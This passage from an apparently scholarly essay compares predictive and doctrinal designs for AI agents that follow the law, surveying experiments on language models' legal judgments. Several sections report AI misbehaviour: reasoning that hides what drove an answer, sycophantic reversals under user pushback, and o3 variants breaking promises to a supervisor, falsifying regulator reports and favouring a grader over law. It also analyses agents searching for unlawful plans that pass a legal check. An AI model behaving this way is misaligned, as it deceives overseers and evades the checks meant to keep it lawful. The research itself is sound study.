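Coin flips are rare, but Cox thinks doubt is common and a rational judge also considers how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that the copying was infringement, but believes that wrongly punishing fair use does twice as much harm as wrongly excusing infringement. Finding infringement then has an expected harm of 0.40 × 2 = 0.8, and finding fair use has an expected harm of 0.60 × 1 = 0.6. The judge therefore rules that the copying was fair use, despite thinking it was probably infringement.

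A judge who explained this in the opinion would change the law, because the legal test would then depend on how unsure that judge felt at the time. Cox therefore expects humble judges to write opinions that sound confident.

*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) disputes the view that people should judge cases because only people can give explanations that match how they decided. Many human opinions would fail that test, which weakens Afrouzi's objection that a machine's arguments would only be added after the decision. But Cox also warns that if builders fix a machine's objective in advance, the machine may be unable to take account of doubts about that objective. For instance, an agent built as a strict textualist couldn't hedge against the possibility that textualism is wrong.

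A system that learns from opinions may also learn to sound more certain than the judges were. A forecaster has an advantage here. If judges found 100 similar disputes evenly balanced, all 100 opinions might sound certain, but each side would win about half the disputes, and a well-calibrated forecaster would give each side a 50% chance.

Cox's argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often judges decide this way. It is also hard to test, because if it is right, opinions will look confident whether or not the judges had doubts. And it undermines doctrine less than it first seems to, because later courts follow the reasons in the opinion and know nothing about the coin. An agent that learns the published reasons is therefore learning what those courts will treat as law.

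### Reasons that language models write down

A language model can write a legal argument for almost any conclusion, and the argument may not be what led it there.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time.

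Both models are now old and the questions weren't about law, so the rates for current agents could be quite different. But developers could test a law-following agent the same way, by telling it that its principal badly wants an act to be lawful, then checking whether its answer changes and whether its reasons mention the principal's wishes.

A predictive agent's written reasons could also be unfaithful, but its scores against real decisions would still support its forecasts. A doctrinal agent depends more on its reasons because they are supposed to be its basis for treating an act as lawful. If they played no part in its conclusion, it wasn't reasoning from doctrine.

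### Changing one fact at a time

Developers can find out what an agent's conclusion depends on without trusting its explanation. They can change one fact and see whether the conclusion changes, much as Steging and colleagues did with age and distance.

Suppose a statute allows a landlord to evict a tenant only if the rent is two months overdue, the tenant has had 30 days' written notice, and a court has ordered the eviction. The test starts with a case that meets all three conditions.

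| Change to the starting case | Right answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lawful | The agent has misread the statute or is too cautious |
| The rent is one month overdue | Unlawful | It ignores how much rent is owed |
| The notice gave 29 days | Unlawful | It checks for a notice but doesn't count the days |
| There is no court order | Unlawful | It ignores the need for an order |
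| The tenant has a different name | Lawful | It relies on who the tenant is |
| The same facts appear in different words | Lawful | It relies on phrasing |

The starting case has to meet every condition. If the landlord had no court order, the eviction would be unlawful with or without proper notice, so changing the notice would reveal nothing.

Developers could also change the name of the judge. This shouldn't change the answer of a doctrinal agent or one that forecasts on legal grounds alone, but an agent that forecasts real rulings by any means available could change its answer and still be working as designed.

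A few tests of each condition aren't enough. An agent that handled the notice condition correctly only 95% of the time would pass ten different tests of it in a row about 60% of the time. Its chance of passing 59 in a row is much smaller:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

Developers who want to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 5% for each condition need it to pass about 60 tests per condition without a mistake. If the agent neglects a condition, they can train it on more cases in which only that condition is missing. They should then test it on other statutes too, because it may have learned to count the days only in eviction notices.

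These tests work only where lawyers agree on the right answer. Nobody can say for certain, for example, which facts decide whether a website's terms bind a visitor who never clicked "I agree". In such cases, developers can still check that the agent's answers change in a sensible direction. If the website displays its terms more prominently and nothing else changes, the agent should not become less likely to conclude that they bind the visitor.

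## What language models do when asked to decide by law

Researchers have also tested US federal judges by changing one fact in a case to see whether the decision changes. Others later gave the same cases to language models, which followed the law more closely than the judges did. This result complicates the case for having an AI agent find the law by predicting what judges will decide.

### A war-crimes appeal

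In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal came from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). Its four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Someone who decided purely by doctrine would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

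Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried a range of prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success.

The size of the sympathy effect is uncertain because only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions. Posner said in a 2026 lecture that the defendant's attributes influenced the judges "at the margins", as reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

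### Which state's law applies

The second experiment concerns a driver who crashes while giving a friend a lift. The friend is injured and sues. The crash happened in one state, but both people live in another, so the court has to choose between the two states' laws.

Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a case of this kind. Some judges decided it as a Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others decided it as a South Dakota court, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, here the state where both people lived. Lawyers call the Wyoming test a rule, because it leaves little to decide, and the South Dakota test a standard, because it calls for judgment. Klerman and Spamann also switched the two states around and varied which side was more sympathetic.

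The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time. But *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports some bias towards the injured passenger. It also reports that judges who should have applied the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the older rule would have required.

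Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the 61 judges, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The published study may have been in the models' training data, and the case tests one narrow question that a careful reader can answer. Still, the judges had the same materials and often answered incorrectly.

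A program that forecast every one of those judges perfectly would therefore have contradicted the experimenters' answer 48% of the time.

An agent usually won't know which judge would hear its case, so it would have to forecast what most judges do. This works in Wyoming, where most judges apply the correct law, but not in South Dakota, where most apply the wrong one. A forecaster that knew only this pattern would choose the law of the place of the accident in every South Dakota case, and by the experimenters' count it would get the law wrong in all of them. It would still predict more of the South Dakota rulings than GPT-5, whose flawless legal reasoning would have predicted fewer than half.

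An agent that forecast an appeals court's decision instead might follow the doctrine again, if appeals judges catch such mistakes. The experiment had no appeal stage, so it can't show whether they would.

### Mistakes or judgment

Whether this counts against prediction depends on why the judges departed from the doctrine. The simplest explanation is that they made mistakes. Choice of law is technical, and Posner said in the lecture that some judges got the facts or the law wrong. If mistakes explain the departures, an agent that decides by predicting judges' rulings will copy their errors.

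The other explanation is that the judges were using discretion the law gives them. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as the original study did, but they accept that a standard gives judges some discretion. A judge in South Dakota could reasonably think that a crash has its closest connection with the place where it happened. On this reading, GPT-5 treated the question as having one right answer when the law allowed more than one, and the forecaster learned something about the law that GPT-5 missed.

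The second explanation is plausible for South Dakota but much harder to accept for Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident and nearly a quarter of the judges still chose the other state's law. It also doesn't fit the war-crimes appeal well, unless the law allows appeals judges to consider their personal feelings about the defendant.

Posner and Saran doubt that following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better judge, since it decided like students whom few people would trust as judges. Their objection matters less for a law-following agent. A judge who softens a harsh rule for a sympathetic defendant may be doing something valuable, and other courts can review the decision. An agent that softened a rule for a sympathetic principal would be favouring its own side, and nobody would review its decision.

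Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training on the "official story" of law. Like Cox, Posner thinks published opinions leave out some of what moved the judge. If that's right, a model trained on all of them could describe the doctrine very well and still predict judges' behavior poorly.

### Asking the same model to decide and to predict

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closest to testing the two methods directly. (Ori Katz is not the Katz who helped build the random forest for the US Supreme Court.) The paper's six experiments used short invented cases in which a legal rule and justice supported opposite outcomes. For example, a claimant might have missed a 30-day deadline by one day because she was in hospital. The experiments covered about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary people and legal professionals,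 including judges.

Katz and Zamir's human participants balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models instead largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, in both their decisions and their stated reasons, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but made little difference to the models.

Katz and Zamir also asked the models to predict what judges would decide, instead of deciding the cases themselves. This comes close to comparing a doctrinal agent with a predictive one, because only the instruction changed. The experiments on the Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights can't isolate the effect of the method, because their forecasters and doctrinal systems used different software and information.

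The new instruction made the models somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. So a developer who builds a predictive agent by telling a language model to predict judges' decisions may get something close to a doctrinal agent, because the model seems to predict that judges will follow the rules about as strictly as it does. An agent meant to capture what courts do might need training on their decisions, like Stiglitz's model.

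A model can give rigid answers and still forecast well. Suppose 60% of judges would reject a late claim. A model that has to name one outcome should predict rejection every time, because no other answer would be right more often. It would then look much more rigid than the judges. The models are clearly poor forecasters only if they predict rejection where most judges would accept the claim, or if they give rejection a 99% probability when the true share is 60%. Asking the models for probabilities and comparing these with the judges' decisions would show whether they make either error.

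Katz and Zamir also found much less variation in the models' answers than in people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports the same pattern in judgments of what is reasonable, which many legal standards depend on. On 19 questions, the models' answers were reliably higher or lower than people's, but the difference was extreme on only four, where a model's answer was above a person's at least 80% of the time, or below it at least that often. A model's typical answer is therefore often one that many people would give. But the consistency of its answers is little evidence of how far people would agree with them, so an agent that took its own consistency as a sign of legal certainty would be overconfident.

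### Predicting a judge from a legal philosophy

Katz and Zamir's models, from 2024 and 2025, had to predict how judges in general would rule. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on particular Supreme Court justices without giving the models the justices' names.

Zheng and colleagues used 110 cases with one majority opinion and one dissent. For each opinion, a model had to predict how a justice on that side had answered the case's main legal question. Its only information about the justice was a profile on 14 dimensions, such as whether the justice gives more weight to a statute's text or its purpose. Models had compiled the profiles from the justices' earlier opinions. The models' labels agreed with those of three law-trained readers about as well as the readers' labels agreed with each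 other.

Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time. The Court had decided all the cases by June 2025, and Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly remembered the results, so this figure doesn't measure forecasting skill. Because dissenters voted against the Court's answer, the models were right about them only 9% of the time. Half of the predictions concerned dissenters, so overall accuracy without a profile was exactly 50%.

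| | Justices in the majority | Dissenting justices | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No profile** | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| **With a profile** | 83% | 41% | 62% |
| **Best model with a profile (Gemini 3.7 Flash)** | 89% | 53% | 71% |

The profiles clearly helped. If they had only added noise to the models' answers, those answers would have moved away from the Court's equally often for both groups, and overall accuracy would have stayed at 50%. But most of the models were still wrong about dissenters more often than right, which suggests that information about a case's outcome makes it hard for them to reason as someone who disagreed with it.

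This is encouraging for the middle position, in which an agent forecasts courts on legal grounds alone, because most of the profile consists of legal views that a lawyer could address in argument. One dimension, on limited versus active government, is close to politics, but leaving it out of the profiles that gave the most weight to recent opinions reduced the average gain only from about 12 percentage points to 10. However, the models may have recognised some justices from their profiles, and the other dimensions can overlap with politics too.

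### Newer models and real criminal cases

The strict formalism of GPT-4o and GPT-5 may be fading. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence, candidate statutes and comparable precedents for real criminal cases from 18 countries, and asked for a charge, an outcome and a sentence. Lawyers and law professors prepared three judgments for each case: the court's own decision, one that applied the statute and ignored the circumstances, and one that relied on grounds the law didn't support. Tu and colleagues then checked which of the three was closest to each model's decision.

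| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |

Across 128 cases, the four commercial models made 53 errors between them, 39 of which came from applying the law too rigidly. They still tend to err in that direction, but much less often than the earlier experiments would suggest. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, tended to err in the opposite direction.

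Tu and colleagues asked the models to decide the cases, not to predict what the courts would do. A doctrinal agent that agrees with the court in nine cases out of ten would seldom disagree with a good predictive agent. The results call for some caution, though, because GPT-5.6 gave exactly the court's sentence in 85% of cases, and two courts applying the same law would be unlikely to agree so closely. The cases were public and already over, so the models may have remembered some of them even though Tu and colleagues had changed the names and removed the outcomes.

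### Keeping a contract or paying for it

In the experiments so far, the models had to say what the law required. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a study of what AI systems think someone should do once the legal consequences are clear. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems. In each case, someone had made a contract and then got a more profitable offer. Breaking the contract would mean paying damages that fully covered the other side's loss.

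Holmes's builder was in the same position, and Holmes thought paying compensation was enough. Others think a contract is a promise, and that compensation doesn't make it right to break one.

GPT-5 advised breaking the contract in 100% of the basic cases, Google's Gemini Pro in 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%.

All the models calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. Because the question included the damages a court would award, they also had the same forecast of what the court would do. They still gave opposite advice, so a better forecast could not have resolved their disagreement.

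GPT-5 and Claude may both have been following the law as they interpreted it. If "unlawful" means anything a court would make someone pay for, breaking the contract is unlawful, and an agent that follows the prediction rule should refuse. If paying damages is a lawful alternative to performing the contract, as Holmes believed, the agent is free to advise the breach. Breach of contract is also outside the areas of law that O'Keefe and colleagues care most about, so they could leave the decision to the principal. Designers have to say which meaning they intend, because otherwise the answer will depend on which model is used.

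Small changes to the prompt also changed the advice, and not always in the same direction. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of advising breach by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points and left GPT-5's at 100%. Adding a clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate by an average of 8.9 points. The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan has found the same effect in experiments with people, who seem to treat an agreed price for breach as permission. This effect has a legal argument behind it, since the parties foresaw the breach and set a price. The effect of the word "attorney" is harder to justify legally, because a client's duties don't depend on the adviser's job title.

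### When the question is close

The models were consistent in these experiments partly because questions about choice of law or missed deadlines have definite legal answers. Models are much less consistent on questions that divide judges.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned real cases into 500 hard questions about which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes chose different sides when asked exactly the same question several times, even with the randomness of their answers set as low as possible.

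Judges have started to consult language models about the meaning of words. In one insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that such answers are not yet fit for use in court. They reworked published examples in which models had interpreted contracts, and found that changing the model, the prompt or a technical setting could change the result. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also found that models gave unstable answers about the ordinary meaning of legal words.

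Grimmelmann and colleagues call this the reliability gap and distinguish it from an epistemic gap, which concerns whether the method measures the right thing. They point out that a survey of breakfast cereal buyers could give the same figure for the sun's temperature every time and still not be evidence of the actual temperature. The reliability gap affects both predictive and doctrinal agents, but the epistemic gap is a bigger problem for doctrinal agents because developers have no record of what a contract really means to check the agents' answers against.

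### Winning over the model

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the result of a case depends on the quality of the lawyer rather than the merits. They took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of these and other models acted as judges. Each side was equally likely to get the better advocate, so if the advocates made no difference, each advocate would win half the time.

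The stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, they won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of this is how law should work, because judges should respond to better arguments. Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case made them slightly more successful, which suggests that legal substance affects the outcome as well as style.

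Suttle and Lillis found that swapping the order of the two sides' arguments, which should not matter, changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. They also gave the models an argument for only one side, always against the answer the model had reached by itself. In one version, the model saw the argument without its earlier answer. In the other, it saw that answer followed by a user arguing against it.

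| Model acting as judge | Winner changes when the order is swapped | Gives in to a one-sided argument | Gives in when a user argues back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The last row shows why a single test can mislead. GPT-5-nano was the hardest judge to sway when both sides argued, but its decision often depended on which side argued first, and most one-sided arguments swayed it. Its resistance when both sides argued probably reflects an inability to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones rather than independent judgment.

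The last column is the most worrying for a law-following agent, because an agent usually hears only from its principal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly held its position when it met the opposing argument fresh, but abandoned it in over half of trials when a user pushed back. Suttle and Lillis put this down to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. An agent with this fault could correctly refuse an order as unlawful and then carry it out after one more message. These were close cases, in which changing one's mind is often reasonable, and newer models may stand firmer. But even a low rate can add up. If each new argument had a separate 10% chance of success, a principal who tried five would succeed with a probability of

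1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

A principal can argue about what a court would do as easily as about what a statute means, so forecasting doesn't remove the problem. But the prediction rule helps in one respect, because it assumes both sides argue the case fully. Developers could add this feature to either kind of agent by having a separate model write the best case against the principal, then asking the agent the question twice, with the two sides' arguments in opposite orders. If the agent's answers differ, the question is too close for it to treat either answer as settled.

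## Where the two methods tell an agent to act differently

Predicting a court's ruling and reasoning from doctrine should usually lead an AI agent to the same answer. The choice of method matters more when no court will rule on the question.

### Rules that no court will enforce

O'Keefe and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important practical limit on forecasting. They cite the legal scholar Trevor Morrison, who points out that many rules binding the US executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a judge.

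The two methods can tell an agent to act differently under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which generally requires the president to withdraw troops from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the operation. Members of Congress have sued presidents over it, but courts have usually dismissed the lawsuits without deciding whether the president broke the law.

Suppose an AI agent schedules supply flights for a military operation that has reached its 61st day. A doctrinal agent would check whether the operation counts as "hostilities" and whether Congress has authorised it. A predictive agent that forecasts real rulings would expect a court to dismiss any lawsuit. Because a dismissal isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, this agent would schedule the flights even if the breach were clear.

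The prediction rule already assumes that the case reaches court and that both sides argue it fully. That isn't enough, because a court can hear full argument and then decide that it has no power to rule. Suppose there is a 95% chance of such a dismissal, and a 90% chance that a court would find a violation if it did rule. The chance of a violation is then

0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045,

and an agent with a threshold of 10% goes ahead. Designers can repair the rule by adding an assumption, M, that the court decides the merits, meaning whether the act was unlawful:

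Act only if P(V | F, A, M) < t.

The estimate is now 90%, so the agent refuses.

The repair works well in O'Keefe and colleagues' example of an AI prison warden that withholds a prisoner's medicine and leaves the prisoner with nobody to sue. The prisoner can't reach a lawyer until the next day, when it is too late for a court order to save their eyesight.

An agent that predicted the outcome of the damages claim would expect the prisoner to lose. But the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment, and in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) the Supreme Court held that the ban covers intentionally interfering with prescribed treatment. An agent that predicted how a court would rule on the merits would therefore be almost certain of a violation, and a doctrinal agent would reach the same conclusion from the same precedent.

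The two methods agree about the warden because courts have already explained the duty in other cases and only the remedy is missing. The repair helps much less with the supply flights. Courts have said little about what counts as hostilities, so a forecaster would have few past rulings to learn from and no later ruling to check its forecast against. It would have to study the wording of the statute, what Congress wanted to achieve and how earlier presidents applied it, as a doctrinal agent would.

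Judges sometimes read a rule narrowly because they don't want to second-guess generals or prison governors. If an agent predicts that an imagined court would be equally cautious, it will give itself the leeway that judges give these officials, even though the judges' caution was about the proper role of courts and not about how officials should behave.

Designers could instead have the agent predict the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose interpretations normally bind the executive branch. Its lawyers work for the president, however, so an agent that treated their opinions as the law could refuse a junior official's unlawful order but not one the lawyers had approved. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to refuse unlawful orders that the office has approved, because the president has some authority to interpret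 the law for the executive branch.

Human officials already have to follow rules that no judge will enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. Agents that treated every unreviewable order as lawful would remove that protection. They also suggest that courts could cancel regulations that came from agents not designed to follow the law, but cancelling an order afterwards wouldn't restore the prisoner's eyesight.

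### Searching for a plan that passes the legal check

An agent often considers many plans before it acts, and this makes even a fairly accurate legal check unreliable. Suppose an agent whose job is to raise profits comes up with 20 unlawful plans, all more profitable than any lawful one. Its legal check wrongly clears each unlawful plan with a probability of 18%, which is also the share of Supreme Court cases that Stiglitz's model got wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unlawful plan passes is

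1 − 0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The agent then chooses the most profitable plan that passed, so it breaks the law 98% of the time.

If a check wrongly cleared 1% of unlawful plans, an agent that came up with 20 such plans would still break the law about 18% of the time. To reduce that risk to 1%, the check could wrongly clear only about one unlawful plan in 2,000. Even then, an agent that came up with 1,000 unlawful plans would have a 39% chance of getting at least one through.

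Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If all 20 plans relied on the same legal mistake, they might pass or fail together, in which case the risk would be 18%. But once the agent finds one unlawful plan that passes because of a shared mistake, it can probably find many similar ones.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can lead the agent to break the law. Suppose the forecaster gives each of 100 plans a 5% chance of being unlawful, and five of them are. If breaking the law makes those five the most profitable, an agent that ranks plans by profit will choose one of them, even though the 5% forecast was correct for the group as a whole.

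A doctrinal check with the same error rate as a predictive one would fail just as often, but its mistakes may be easier to catch. A reviewer can do little with a bare forecast of a 4% risk. If the agent argues that a plan is lawful because the customers consented, the reviewer can look for the consent forms.

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the unlawful plans that pass the check. If the agent stops and asks for help after a rejection, the chance that it carries out an unlawful plan is

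0.98 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29.

If it simply submits its next most profitable plan, each unlawful plan has a 0.18 × 0.30 = 5.4% chance of getting past both the check and the reviewer, and the overall risk is

1 − 0.946²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So stopping after a rejection would more than halve the risk without any improvement in the reviewer's skill.

A reviewer may also catch fewer mistakes than this, because the search favours plans that are convincingly argued as well as profitable. A predictive agent can give reasons for its forecasts too, so doctrine has only a small advantage here.

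Some plans may not clearly break any rule. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial information and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, some of them too complicated for people to notice. A forecasting agent could rate such a scheme low-risk because nobody has yet lost a case over it. A doctrinal agent that looked only at a statute's wording might approve it too, while one that considered the statute's purpose would have a better chance of spotting the problem.

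Kolt suggests that an agent with Hart's internal point of view might respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter, but calls it an open question whether anyone can build one. Such an agent might also avoid much of the search problem because it would consider the law while thinking of plans, as a law-abiding employee does, rather than draft 20 frauds and send them to the legal department. If it produced only two unlawful plans, the chance that at least one passed would fall from 98% to 33%.

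### Training an agent against its legal check

Developers could make the search problem worse by using the legal check in training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the legal check is the grader, the agent may learn to get plans past the check rather than to obey the law.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that models can become more responsive to what they believe a grader rewards as this kind of training continues. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse.

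In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, in which the models could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar change.

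Højmark and colleagues also ran tests of coding style in which the grader's preference conflicted with an invented EU law, the "Digital Code Clarity Act". For example, the law might require one way of writing a loop while the grader preferred another. On average across 14 coding tests, later model versions favored the grader over the law more strongly than earlier ones did.

This is weak evidence about how models treat real laws. The invented law concerned trivial matters of style, and the researchers included it because they expected the models to give it little weight. The increase was also small or uncertain in some tests. Released models have had safety training, so they may behave differently.

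A doctrinal agent could likewise learn to write whatever arguments its grader likes. But Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model that tracks a grader's approval has nothing to make it behave as intended when no grader is present. A predictive agent that treated courts as its grader would be in a similar position with the supply flights, unless its designers had told it to imagine a ruling on the merits.

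Developers could reserve a second legal check for testing. They could also adapt the experiment by training copies of an agent to believe that its legal check permits something that courts forbid. If the copies then did that thing, it would show that the agent follows the check rather than the law.

### Claims that nobody brings

Forecasts can also change the law they predict. Stiglitz expects accurate forecasts to do a lot of good, because people who know how a court would rule can comply in advance or settle disputes cheaply. Courts would then have more time for cases in which the law is uncertain.

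Courts can change the law only when someone brings a case, and a case that could change the law often looks like a losing one. Suppose 40 people each have a claim with a 10% chance of overturning a bad precedent. If they don't know the odds and all sue, four would win on average. If each sees an accurate forecast and gives up, the precedent survives, even though each person's decision was sensible.

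Stiglitz gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. An 1896 precedent, *Plessy v. Ferguson*, had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign against segregation, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on the Court's earlier decisions would probably have predicted that Marshall would lose.

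Marshall's side went ahead despite those doubts, so forecasts would make such cases rarer but not end them. Stiglitz thinks most legal change comes from less famous cases, in which a court finds a reason not to apply an old ruling to new facts. Each of these cases matters little, so few people would notice if they stopped.

Doctrinal agents could slow legal change too. In 1950, one working for a segregated school would have treated segregation as lawful because *Plessy* allowed it. The two methods differ more when an agent advises a family that wants to sue. A doctrinal agent could explain that *Plessy* was against them but that later decisions had weakened it, and a lawyer could use those decisions to argue their case. A forecast of a 10% chance of winning would mainly give the family a reason not to sue.

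When people settle, courts also publish fewer opinions. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that US state courts were deciding fewer disputes about online consumer contracts and so had fewer chances to develop the law. The start-up founder's agent has to work out whether a website's terms bind it, and both methods are less reliable for this when there are few rulings on similar questions.

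The shortage of new rulings could partly correct itself. If it makes forecasts worse, people will misjudge their chances more often and end up in court, where judges will issue new rulings. Stiglitz thinks this would stop the law from becoming meaningless, but doesn't assume the resulting balance would be healthy.

### When courts and agents use the same software

Judges may start to rely on forecasts too. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice John Roberts said in March 2026 that a judge might need "a great deal of courage" to go against a confident algorithm.

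If judges defer to a forecaster, it will seem to become more accurate. Suppose landlords win 60% of a certain kind of close case. A program that always predicts a win for the landlord is right 60% of the time. Now suppose that in half of these cases the judge simply follows the program, and in the other half judges decide as before. Landlords then win

0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80

of the cases. The program's accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, although it has learned nothing and the statute hasn't changed. This weakens one of the main arguments for forecasts, which is that people can check them against court decisions.

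Kolt expects AI agents to take on several roles in the legal system. They have to obey the law, use it when they make contracts or go to court, and increasingly help write and enforce it. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a ChatGPT-written law about water meters, and some US federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions.

Many companies' agents and judges' drafting assistants are likely to be built on the same few models. If an agent and a judge's assistant share a model, the agent may predict the ruling correctly because the assistant makes the same mistakes. Courts would also agree with an agent that used that model to reason from doctrine. In neither case would the agreement be good evidence that the model had understood the law.

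An agent can also influence later forecasts by choosing which disputes to fight. Suppose a landlord's agent has ten disputes over the same lease clause and would lose six of them in court. It settles those six and wins the other four. A program that learned only from the published rulings would predict that landlords always win disputes over the clause. A ban on improper influence wouldn't prevent this, because it involves no bribery or perjury. A doctrinal agent would see the same four rulings, but it could notice that, for example, all four tenants had missed several rent payments and the tenant in its current dispute hadn't.

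### Making judges harder to predict

Stiglitz concludes that societies are best off with some predictive power but not too much, and suggests that courts could control it through the information they release.

The easiest change would be for appeals courts to wait longer before naming the judges who will hear a case. The federal appeals court in Washington usually names them about two months before the hearing, originally to encourage settlements. Several others wait until the morning of the hearing. Courts could also publish more opinions without naming their author, which would make it harder to learn each judge's views. The most drastic option is to publish no dissents, as at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

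These measures would affect litigants more than law-following agents. An agent usually decides what to do before anyone has sued, so it doesn't know the judges' names under any of these measures. Unsigned opinions could make a difference, because an agent that knew a court's reasons but not how each judge voted would have to base its forecasts more on doctrine. But hiding dissents would remove legal arguments that later courts sometimes adopt, which would hurt both kinds of agent.

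### Predictability and the rule of law

Some scholars would like much more prediction. The legal scholar Benjamin Alarie has described a future "legal singularity", in which data and software have removed almost all legal uncertainty and anyone can find out immediately how the law applies to them. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, calls Alarie's 2023 book with Abdi Aidid the most developed plan for reorganising law around real-time prediction.

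In *Will the 'Legal Singularity' Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, Weber (2020) accepts that this would make the legal system more efficient but argues that it would damage the rule of law. Weber distinguishes two reasons for wanting predictable law. The first, from Thomas Hobbes, is that people can plan their lives if they know what the state will do. The second, from John Locke, is that fixed, public rules protect people from arbitrary power, because citizens can hold officials to them. Software that correctly predicted every decision but couldn't explain any of them would help people plan but wouldn't help them challenge officials.

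Weber also worries that such software would undermine the idea that the same law applies to everyone. It might give two neighbours different forecasts about identical fences because it had found that judges treat people like one of them differently from people like the other. Even if both forecasts were correct, neither neighbour would learn the rule about fences.

The best reply is that predictability is part of the rule of law. As Stiglitz notes, legal philosophers as different as Hart, Raz and Lon Fuller all thought that law should guide people's conduct, and it can't do that if nobody knows what courts will do. Fuller imagined a king, Rex, whose subjects complained that they needed to know the rules in advance to act on them. People who can't afford a lawyer are in a similar position today, and a reliable forecast could help them a great deal. The need may be greatest in criminal procedure,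 where people can lose their liberty and where outcomes were among the hardest for Stiglitz's model to predict.

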